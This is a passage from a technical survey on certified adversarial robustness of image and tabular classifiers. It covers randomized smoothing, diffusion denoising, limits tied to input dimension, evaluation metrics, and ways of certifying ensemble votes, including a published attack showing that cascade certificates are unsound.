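The second sample has to be fresh because a class chosen for being the most common in one sample tends to be overrepresented in it. The lower limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability exactly α. It exceeds the true probability with probability at most α. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and α is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.145, instead of the 1.163 that the observed share of 0.99 would give.

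Even if all n copies agree, some uncertainty remains, so the lower confidence limit is α^(1/n) rather than 1. For 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of about 3.8σ, which is the largest that any input can get with that sample size, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere.

A deployed system also has to estimate its ordinary predictions from samples. Cohen and colleagues use a separate test that returns the leading class only if it is clearly ahead of the runner-up. With 100 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.25, the test abstained on 12% of ImageNet images and classified 65% correctly. Most of the abstentions were on images that G misclassifies. As with other systems that abstain, an attacker can still force abstentions with changes inside the certified radius, in this case by pushing the vote close to a tie.

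### Making the base classifier withstand noise

The theorem holds for every base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier classifies noisy images correctly. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius it can certify with 100,000 samples. Clean training images contain no such noise, so Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. added the same kind of noise to the images they trained on.

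Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. Their attack alters the image to lower the network's average probability for the true class over several noisy copies. The network then trains on noisy copies of the altered image. At radius 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Attacking the base network alone during training worked noticeably worse.

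Another approach is to remove the noise before classifying. The base classifier is then a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, and the theorem applies to the pair as to any other F. A different group led by Salman tried this in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose, but certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Image generators of this type learn to undo Gaussian noise, which is exactly the task. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image of the form

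√a_t · image + √(1 − a_t) · standard noise,

where a_t falls as t rises. To match noise of standard deviation σ, the method picks the step at which (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a_t, and has the model estimate the clean image. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each L2 radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
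| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16.0% | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Purpose-built denoiser, 2020 | 33.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Best of all methods before the diffusion denoiser | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser is far ahead at small radii and well behind at a radius of 3.0. Part of its lead comes from larger models and more data. Its classifier alone has 305 million parameters and reaches 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues used a much smaller network, a ResNet-50.

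Smoothing also achieves higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz networks of the previous section. At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing reached 54.3% and LipNeXt reached 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% at radius 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier, while LipNeXt reached 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. However, LipNeXt's guarantees are deterministic and require only one run of the network.

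A single denoising step works better here than the many steps a diffusion model usually takes to generate an image. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first estimate uses all the information in the noisy image, and that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that the variance from extra steps lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet.

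Denoising in a single step also introduces errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the clean one plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the mismatch grows with σ. This may help explain the weak results at large radii. Retraining the diffusion model would take a lot of computation, so they train the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoiser's errors disrupt classification as much as possible. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

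### Why one noise level is not enough

With σ = 0.25, testing 100,000 noisy copies of an image cannot certify a radius above about 0.95. A larger σ raises this limit but hides more of the image. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion method with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certifies 32.2% at radius 0.5 and 19.3% at radius 1, but accuracy at radius 0 drops from 86.6% to 48.0%. The best noise level also differs from image to image.

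Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the proof. The theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. If the system picks a different σ at x + δ, it uses a different smoothed classifier there, which the certificate at x does not cover. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which an earlier method of this kind returns a false radius. One earlier repair stored a ball around each certified input and kept later balls from overlapping it, but this makes the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

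*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level σ only has to be constant near the input. If the system uses the same σ everywhere within distance R₁ of x, and the smoothed classifier with that σ is certified at x to distance R₂, the prediction is constant within the smaller of R₁ and R₂. This is because within R₁ the system is identical to a smoothed classifier with fixed σ, so the original theorem applies.

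R₁ comes from treating the choice of σ as a classification problem. A second network, itself smoothed with a fixed σ of 1, picks one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Its certificate proves that the chosen noise level stays the same within R₁ of the input. The two certificates' failure probabilities add up, so each gets half of the permitted 0.1%. This barely reduces the certified radius. If 99% of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the radius for σ = 1 falls from 2.290 to 2.288. The whole system takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

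The table shows their ImageNet results. Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method, always uses the largest noise level that yields a certificate.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

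Dual smoothing beats Multiscale by 3 to 7 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and loses by 8 at radius 2. Fixed noise of 0.5 is better than either at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, even though the dual smoothing classifier was also fine-tuned. But a single dual smoothing system scores only a few points below fixed noise at these radii and can still certify some images at radius 2. For someone who cares about one particular radius, fixed noise is the better choice of the two on these results.

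### Why L-infinity certificates weaken with dimension

Gaussian noise gives an L2 radius, and the L-infinity radius is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. To cover an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the L2 radius has to be about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, this requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range. On CIFAR-10's smaller images, a σ of about 0.46 would be enough for the same L-infinity radius.

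Three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise can't remove the problem for L-infinity, although Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Blum and colleagues proved that noise that guarantees an L-infinity radius r for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least a constant times r√d in almost every pixel. Yang and colleagues proved that certificates based only on how often the base classifier returns each label under noise can't reach useful accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/√d. Kumar and colleagues found the same rate for a broad class of noise distributions in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. These results don't rule out methods that use more information about the base classifier than these label frequencies.

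The effect of resolution is less clear than these rates imply, because a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. If an image shows the same content with four times as many pixels along each side, σ can therefore be about four times as large, which cancels the increase in √d. Cohen and colleagues make this argument for L2 radii. It is weaker when the classifier needs the fine detail that averaging removes.

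Dimension can weaken L2 certificates too. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studied class regions with simple shapes and found a case where the largest certified radius falls as the dimension rises. This can happen, for example, when a class occupies a ball of radius 1. Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so most noisy copies of the ball's centre land outside it unless σ is below about 1/√d. With d = 3,072 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius at the centre is at most about 0.07, although the base classifier's boundary is at distance 1. The paper also found that strong noise can make a narrow class region vanish from the smoothed classifier.

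### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a model by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this metric. A classifier that always returns the same class gets a unanimous vote on every input, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of samples rises. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, such a classifier scores 0.913 at 200 samples per input. This is higher than the 0.909 scored by a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, although the order is reversed at 100 samples.

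The measure also gives far more weight to gains on easy images than to gains on hard ones. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To test whether this had influenced research, Sun and colleagues changed ordinary noise training to favour easy images. They dropped hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still make it misclassify the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the best earlier method. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

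Earlier methods also do better than plain noise training at large radii and worse at small radii. Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real progress, but object that the average hides losses elsewhere. Seven of the ten papers they examined that claimed a new best result relied on the average alone. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as Carlini and colleagues do. When sample sizes differ between papers, they suggest publishing the distribution of p over the test set, so that readers can calculate the certified accuracy for any number of samples.

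## When several models agree, is the answer certified?

The vote in randomized smoothing gives a guarantee only because the added noise limits how fast the vote shares can change as the input moves. An ensemble takes a vote among several models, called its members, on the same input, and nothing comparable limits how fast their votes can change. Five members that all answer "cat" at x may all answer "dog" at an input very close to x.

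Such joint failures are common because adversarial examples transfer. An input altered to fool one network often fools others, even if they have a different design or separately collected training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to patterns in the training data that predict the label well on ordinary images but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

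Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that if two models use entirely separate parts of the input, an adversarial example made for only one of them cannot fool the other. In one of its experiments, more than 60% of the altered inputs transferred between two accurate models. After a change to the training data, each model was still easy to fool, but by different alterations, and an attacker could fool both at once by combining them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found poor transfer between networks trained with labels and networks trained by contrastive learning, which compares images with one another instead. Mixing kinds of training may therefore make an ensemble harder to attack, but it doesn't prove that the ensemble is robust, because an attacker who knows all the members can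 search for a single input that fools them together.

A recent defence shows that agreement can be misleading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined predictions from several layers of one network, which received noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Their combination rule, CrossMax, adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses each class's third-highest score across the layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with its official code. It kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

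Zhang and colleagues then attacked a copy of the system in which a plain average replaced CrossMax, and tried the resulting images on the real one. This alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, taking more steps and using a different loss lowered accuracy to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. CrossMax had mostly hidden the gradient, like the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. The tests used only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is far too large for the small sample to explain. These figures correct an earlier version of the evaluation, which exaggerated the damage because a bug allowed changes larger than the stated radius.

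### Returning the first certified answer

An ensemble could rely on its members' certificates rather than on their agreement. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, did this with a cascade of networks. They had noticed that certified training drove many of a network's weights to zero, leaving much of its capacity unused, and they hoped that further networks could certify the images that the first one could not. They trained the first network on all the training images and each later one only on images that no earlier network had certified. To classify a new image, the cascade tries its members in order and returns the label of the first one that certifies its own prediction. If no member does, it returns "no certificate".

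With residual networks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the cascade raised reported certified accuracy from 53.9% to 63.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%. But Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificates are correct.

Two members and a single-number input are enough to show the problem. Suppose the radius is 1. Member A, which comes first, answers "cat" below −0.8 and "dog" above it. Member B answers "cat" below 2 and "dog" above it.

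At the input 0, A outputs "dog", but its boundary is only 0.8 away, so A has no certificate. B outputs "cat" and its boundary is 2 away, so B certifies its output. The cascade returns "cat" and labels it certified for every change of up to 1.

At the input 0.5, A's boundary is 1.3 away. A now certifies "dog", and the cascade returns that label without running B. A change of 0.5 has therefore flipped an answer the cascade had certified at radius 1.

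B's certificate proves that B keeps answering "cat", but not that the cascade keeps using B. Returning "no certificate" in doubtful cases wouldn't help, because both of these answers come with a certificate. Dual smoothing, described in the previous section, makes a similar choice between noise levels, and it is sound because it certifies the choice as well as the prediction.

### Attacking the cascades

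Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack, CasA, and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had published. CasA searches the ball around x for an input where the first member to certify predicts a different label from the cascade's label at x. A sound member that predicts "cat" at x cannot certify "dog" anywhere within the radius, so CasA can ignore most members that agree with the cascade at x. It uses the members' scores as a rough guide because computing real certificates at every step would be slow. This cut the time for a batch of 32 digits from 4.34 minutes to 0.06.

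The table gives results for L-infinity changes. Accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy, but for these cascades it always was.

| Images and network | Radius | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
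| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |

In the first row, CasA found an adversarial example for 89% of the digits that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. On CIFAR-10 the share was between 10% and 18%, but it was below 4% for L2 changes of 36/255.

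Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results show this in only seven of their fifteen settings, all on MNIST. In every CIFAR-10 setting, the cascade's accuracy under attack stayed above its best member's certified accuracy. This doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 cascades are more robust than their best members, because a stronger attack could lower their accuracy further.

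The MNIST results may also overstate how much the attack harms the original design. In the version that Mangal and colleagues attacked, the last member answers whenever no member has a certificate, and CasA exploits this. The original cascade would return "no certificate" in those cases, so some of the wrong answers would have been refusals. Mangal and colleagues do not report how many. The counterexample applies to both versions, so the published certified accuracies of cascades are invalid.

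### A sound way to count votes

A vote among members can be certified if the count allows for the worst that the uncertified members could do. In the rule that Mangal and colleagues propose, each member returns a label and says whether it can certify that label at radius r. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes, and certifies it if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

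A model with a certificate casts the same vote for every input within the given distance of the original. An attacker may be able to change the other models' votes, and in the worst case they all go to the same rival class. The winning class is therefore sure to stay ahead if its certified votes outnumber each rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes, including those originally cast for the winner.

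With five members, the rule works out as follows.

| Certified votes | Uncertified votes | Comparison | Certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 cat | any 2 | 3 > 2 | yes |
| 2 cat | 2 cat, 1 dog | 2 > 3 | no |
| 2 cat, 1 dog, 1 fox, 1 bird | none | 2 > 1 | yes |

In the middle row, four of the five members agree, but the ensemble has no certificate. In the last row, only two agree, but no change to the input within the given distance can alter their votes. The rule is sound but incomplete, because it assumes that one altered input could make every uncertified member switch to the same rival class, and such an input may not exist.

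When each member has a certified radius instead of a yes or no at one radius, the ensemble's answer is certified up to the largest radius that a majority supports. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, find this radius by sorting the members' radii from largest to smallest and going down the list until the members counted so far hold more than half of the total weight. If five equally weighted members all answer "cat" with radii of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the ensemble's radius is 0.5.

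### How much voting can gain

Suppose three members each have a certified accuracy of 50% on 100 images. Together they supply 150 correct certified votes. With three members, the rule requires at least two such votes for an image, so the ensemble can certify at most 75 images. Mangal and colleagues give an arrangement that reaches this limit. One member certifies images 1 to 50, another certifies 26 to 75, and the third certifies 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 images has exactly two certified votes.

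The number of images the ensemble certifies depends on how much its members' certified images overlap. If all three members certify the same 50 images, voting adds none. If they share 25 and each certifies another 25 that no other member does, the ensemble certifies only the shared 25, half as many as each member certifies alone.

Mangal and colleagues found no gain on real data. They first used the members from the published cascades. With equal votes, the large networks had a certified accuracy of 18.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 52.7% for the best member. One MNIST ensemble had 0.01%. The later members had trained only on what the earlier ones failed to certify, so their certificates hardly overlapped. Learning a weight for each member avoided most of the loss, but in most cases one member received more than 99% of the weight, so the ensemble was almost the same as that network.

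Mangal and colleagues then trained three members on all the data, changing only the random seed. On MNIST at 0.1, equal voting certified 95.56%, against 95.61% for the best member. On CIFAR-10 it certified 43.5% against 46.4% at 2/255, and 37.1% against 46.1% for L2 changes of 36/255. They conclude that the members were too similar. That fits the MNIST result, but the nine-point drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that the members either certified rather different images or differed in quality. Across 23 settings, neither equal nor learned weights beat the best single member.

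An ensemble can also be used as a single base classifier, which avoids counting its members' certificates. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding noise to the input and smoothing the combined vote.

### Unanimity with the right to abstain

If an ensemble may abstain, only one member needs a certificate to rule out a change to another label. Under a unanimity rule, the ensemble returns a label only when all its members agree, and otherwise abstains. Suppose one member certifies "cat" at x. That member answers "cat" everywhere in the certified ball around x, so the ensemble cannot return any other label there. An attacker can make other members disagree, but this only causes the ensemble to abstain.

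Any member can supply the certificate, and which member does so can vary from image to image. The cascade was meant to allow this too. Requiring unanimity makes it safe, because a member without a certificate can still block an answer by disagreeing. In the example with A and B, the two models disagree at both 0 and 0.5, so an ensemble that requires unanimity gives no answer at either point.

If the ensemble answers only when its members are unanimous and at least one of them has a certificate of radius ε, it also never gives different labels to two inputs within ε of each other. A single model needs certificates of only ε/2 for this, as the first section explained. The ensemble needs the full ε because the certificates at the two inputs may come from different members.

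Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, tested unanimity on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. They trained ten networks, each to be provably robust on images of one particular digit. On unaltered test images, the ensemble had these results:

| Outcome | Share of test images |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, and certified against a wrong unanimous answer | 85.4% |
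| Correct, but not certified | 4.8% |
| Abstained because the members disagreed | 9.7% |
| Wrong, with all ten members agreeing | 0.1% |

A single network of the same design, trained to be robust on every digit, had a certified accuracy of 72.7% and an error rate of 5.0%. Five networks, each covering two digits, did nearly as well as ten networks. They had a certified accuracy of 84.1% and abstained on 8.1% of inputs.

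These percentages are not directly comparable, because the ensemble's certificate is a weaker guarantee. The single network is guaranteed to keep giving the right answer on 72.7% of the images. The ensemble is guaranteed only to avoid giving a wrong answer on 85.4%, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain on most of those. To rule out abstention, all ten members would need certificates for the same image. The network responsible for the digit 3 had certificates for only 8.5% of all test images, since it was trained to resist changes to 3s alone. The single network was also a weak baseline, since the best single networks in the published cascades certify over 95% of MNIST images at this radius, with the stronger guarantee.

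Specialised members make majority voting almost impossible to certify. Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images for a majority of five, because three members would need certificates for the same digit. Requiring unanimity makes the ensemble abstain whenever members disagree. Each added member makes disagreement on clean images more likely, and on harder tasks than MNIST the abstentions could become too frequent to accept. Jonas and Evans suggest tolerating a few dissenting members or treating related classes as the same answer. Tolerating dissent would require more certificates, because a single certified member could be outvoted if one dissenter were allowed.

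### Votes over parts of an image

The models in an ensemble need no certificates of their own if an attacker can affect only a few of them. This is possible when the attack is confined to one part of the image, as with a sticker on a road sign. In a patch attack, the attacker chooses where to place a small square and can change every pixel inside it by any amount.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) classifies an image many times with one network, each time showing it a single vertical band of pixels and hiding the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns, and a band 4 pixels wide starts at each one, wrapping around at the edge, which makes 32 bands. The final prediction is the class with the most votes.

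A patch covering columns 11 to 15 touches the 8 bands that start at columns 8 to 15. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. The pixels in the other 24 bands are unchanged, so those votes cannot change. Each of the 8 affected bands can switch its vote from the winner to a rival, which reduces the lead by 2. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. For example, a vote of 25 to 7 can shrink to 17 to 15 at worst. A vote of 24 to 8 can become a tie, which is safe only if the rule for breaking ties favours the original winner.

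The argument still works when the network may abstain on a band or vote for several classes, because each affected band can change any class's count by at most one. Allowing abstentions and multiple votes helped a great deal on MNIST, where many bands are entirely black and a forced vote would be a guess, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10.

An earlier smoothing method for sparse changes gave the network randomly scattered pixels, which are more likely to include part of the patch than a band or block is. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four random pixels include an attacked one 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block does so 25% of the time. A band or block is also easier to recognise than isolated pixels. There are few enough bands or blocks to check every one, so the certificate is deterministic. It takes 32 runs of the network on CIFAR-10, compared with 10,000 to 100,000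 for the random version.

Against 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% ordinary accuracy. The previous method, based on interval bounds, had reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On MNIST the interval method still had the higher certified accuracy, at 60.4% against 52.4%. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, band voting certified 13.9% of images and had 44.6% ordinary accuracy. The certified figure is low, but it is about equal to the 14% accuracy that the leading uncertified defence kept under a strong attack.

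The same votes can certify an answer against patches of different sizes. A vote of 29 to 3 is safe against patches up to 9 pixels wide, because a 9-pixel patch touches 12 bands and can reduce the lead of 26 by at most 24. PatchGuard, a later defence, certifies more images at the patch size it is set for, but *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard has no guarantee against slightly larger patches.

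Band voting gives no certificate against small changes spread over the whole image, because they alter pixels in every band. When Levine and Feizi ran an L-infinity attack, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended network.

### Exact votes among decision stumps

For some simple ensembles, a program can exactly calculate how random noise affects the vote, without sampling. A decision stump checks whether one feature of the input, such as a patient's blood pressure, is above a threshold, and returns one of two values. An ensemble of stumps averages these values and picks one of two classes depending on whether the average exceeds 0.5. These ensembles are often used for data in tables.

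Horváth and colleagues smooth these ensembles with independent noise on every feature. They first merge all stumps that use the same feature into one step function. Each merged function depends on a different feature, so the outputs under noise are independent. The probability of each output is the probability that the noisy feature falls between two thresholds, which the normal distribution gives directly. They then go through the features one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible running total of the outputs.

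Take three stumps on three different features, each returning 1 above its threshold and 0 below. If each feature lies one unit above its threshold and the noise has σ = 1, each stump returns 1 with probability 0.841. The table then develops like this:

| Stumps counted | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.267 | 0.708 | – |
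| 3 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.337 | 0.596 |

The average exceeds 0.5 when the total is 2 or 3, which happens with probability 0.932. The formula from the previous section, σ·Φ⁻¹(p), gives a certified L2 radius of about 1.49. In a larger ensemble with many different output values, the number of possible totals would grow exponentially, so Horváth and colleagues round each value to one of about 100 levels. The certificate is exact for the rounded ensemble.

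The probability is exact, so an unlucky sample cannot make the certificate wrong, and the certified radius is no longer limited to about 3.8σ, as it is with 100,000 samples. Exact calculation raised the average certified radius by 33% over sampling for a classifier that tells the digits 1 and 5 apart. It is also fast, taking 1.2 seconds in total to certify about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 with more than 500 stumps.

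On those images, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.8 was 89.6%, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for stumps. Ordinary accuracy rose from 86.3% to 96.3%. On a breast cancer dataset, the best version reached 82.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.7, up from 60.6%. Part of these gains comes from training, since Horváth and colleagues choose each stump's threshold and values to suit the noise.

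Tables often contain categories as well as numbers, and an L2 distance between two categories, such as two occupations, has no clear meaning. The method adds noise only to the numbers. For the categories, it calculates how far changing each one could shift the average and assumes that the attacker changes the most damaging ones. On the Adult census dataset, balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was 77.5% without an attack. Certified balanced accuracy was 68.1% for numerical changes up to an L2 distance of 0.5, and 53.9% if the attacker could also change one category.

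The method does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of decision trees. A tree checks several features in sequence, so two trees that share a feature are not independent under noise, and the program cannot combine their outputs one feature at a time.

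## Can an ensemble prove more than its best member?

In tests by Mangal and colleagues, counting certified votes never beat the best single member. An ensemble can do better if its certificate uses the members' scores, because these show how close each member is to changing its answer. Such ensembles have achieved larger certified radii in experiments, though the gains are mostly modest. In theory, agreement can also prove that a label is correct, but only if all the classifiers that fit the training data agree, and there are far more of these than any real ensemble contains.

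### Averaging the scores

Suppose two members both predict class A, with B and C as the rival classes. The first member scores A above B by 1 and above C by 3. The second scores A above B by 3 and above C by 1. If each of these leads, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L, each member has a certified radius of 1/L. Averaging the scores gives A a lead of 2 over both rivals. An average of functions with constant L has a constant of at most L, so the ensemble has a certified radius of 2/L, twice that of either member.

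This works because the members have different closest rivals. If the leads were (1, 3) and (2, 3), the average lead over B would be 1.5, and the ensemble's radius of 1.5/L would fall between the members' radii of 1/L and 2/L. In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if the members agree on the top two classes and the certificate uses the same limits on slope for every class, every input change the ensemble certifies is also certified by at least one member. They expect such agreement to be common when an ensemble is small and its members were trained similarly.

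Even in the best case, there is little to gain when one member already has a large lead. Suppose the scores are probabilities over K classes, all members are equally smooth, and the best member's lead is m. The ensemble's lead is then at most

m + (1 − m)·(K − 2)/(2(K − 1)).

With ten classes, a lead of 0.2 can grow to 0.56, but a lead of 0.9 can only grow to 0.94.

Averaging can also destroy a certificate. If one of two members scores class A above class B by 2 and the other scores B above A by 2, the average is a tie and the certified radius is zero, although each member had a certificate. Petrov and colleagues generated 1,000 small ensembles with random class probabilities. With equal weights, only a handful had a larger lead than their best member, and about half had a smaller lead than their worst. In their tests on real networks, the ensemble's certified radius was smaller than its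 members' on more than half of the inputs.

If all the members predict the same class, the ensemble's certificate is provably at least as large as the smallest member's. A system could get this guarantee for every answer by answering only when its members agree, but it would then never correct a member's mistake.

### Members that fail in different places

Those results use fixed limits on how steep each member can be, so they can miss slopes that cancel when the members are combined. The two-neuron network shows how much this can matter. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the boundary point nearest to (0, 0) is (1.25, 0). Replacing x₁ with −x₁ gives a mirror-image network whose nearest boundary point is (−1.25, 0). Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, the average of the two margins is

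2.5 − (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 = 2.5 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

The boundary is now at distance 2.5, twice as far away, even with only two classes and so only one rival class. At every point inside the larger ball, at least one member still gives the original answer, by a wide enough margin to outweigh the other member.

The certification method determines how much of this improvement can be proved. Each member has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 2, so the average's constant is at most 2, and dividing the margin by 2 still gives an L2 radius of only 1.25. Linear bounds on the whole four-neuron ensemble certify an L-infinity radius of 1.25, up from 0.833 for one member. Branch and bound finds the exact L-infinity radius, which is 2.5.

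Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, turn the idea into a general condition. Let β limit how fast each member's gradient can change per unit of distance. The ensemble is robust at radius r if, for every rival class,

length of the average gradient ≤ (average lead)/r − β·r,

where the gradient is that of the lead. It is not robust if the average gradient is longer than (average lead)/r + β·r, and between the two limits the condition doesn't settle the question.

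For linear members, β is zero, so the condition is exact. If two linear members have equal leads and equally long gradients at an angle θ to each other, the ensemble's radius is 1/cos(θ/2) times either member's. This factor is 1 when the gradients are parallel, 1.15 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. Larger leads also increase the radius. For ordinary networks, β is too large for the condition to certify much.

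### Smoothing the ensemble

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including an ensemble. The ensemble labels each noisy copy of the input by averaging its members' scores, and the share of copies given the most common label determines the certified radius, as it does for a single model.

Suppose there are two classes and, under noise, a member's margin follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The margin is positive on 84.1% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of σ. Averaging k such members leaves the mean at 1 and multiplies the variance by

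(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between two members' margins under the same noise. With five members and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.6 and the standard deviation to about 0.77. The margin is then positive on 90.2% of the copies, and the radius rises to about 1.29σ. Further members help less and less, because the variance can't fall below ζ. The radius in this example therefore can't exceed 1/√0.5, or about 1.41σ.

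This calculation follows Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. They trained 50 small networks that differed only in their random seed and measured how similarly the scores responded to noise. The correlation was 0.82, much higher than in the example, so averaging out the effect of the noise could increase the radius by at most about 10%.

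The networks also differed in their scores on the clean image, and these differences were almost uncorrelated, so averaging many members nearly removes them. Under the researchers' model, going from one network to 50 would raise the expected radius for one image by 191%, and most of that gain must come from averaging out differences in training. Giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies would raise it by only 28%, because extra copies improve the estimate of the vote share but do not change the share itself.

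An ensemble evens out differences in training, so it improves more on a member that happens to have a small margin on an image than on one that happens to have a large margin. On any given image, the member with the largest margin may have a larger radius than the ensemble. But different members have the largest margin on different images, so the ensemble can still have a higher certified accuracy than every member over a whole test set.

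The table gives certified accuracy for one network and then for an ensemble, at four L2 radii. The CIFAR-10 ensembles have ten members and use σ = 0.5, while the ImageNet ensembles have three and use σ = 1. Consistency training rewards a network for giving similar predictions on different noisy copies of an image.

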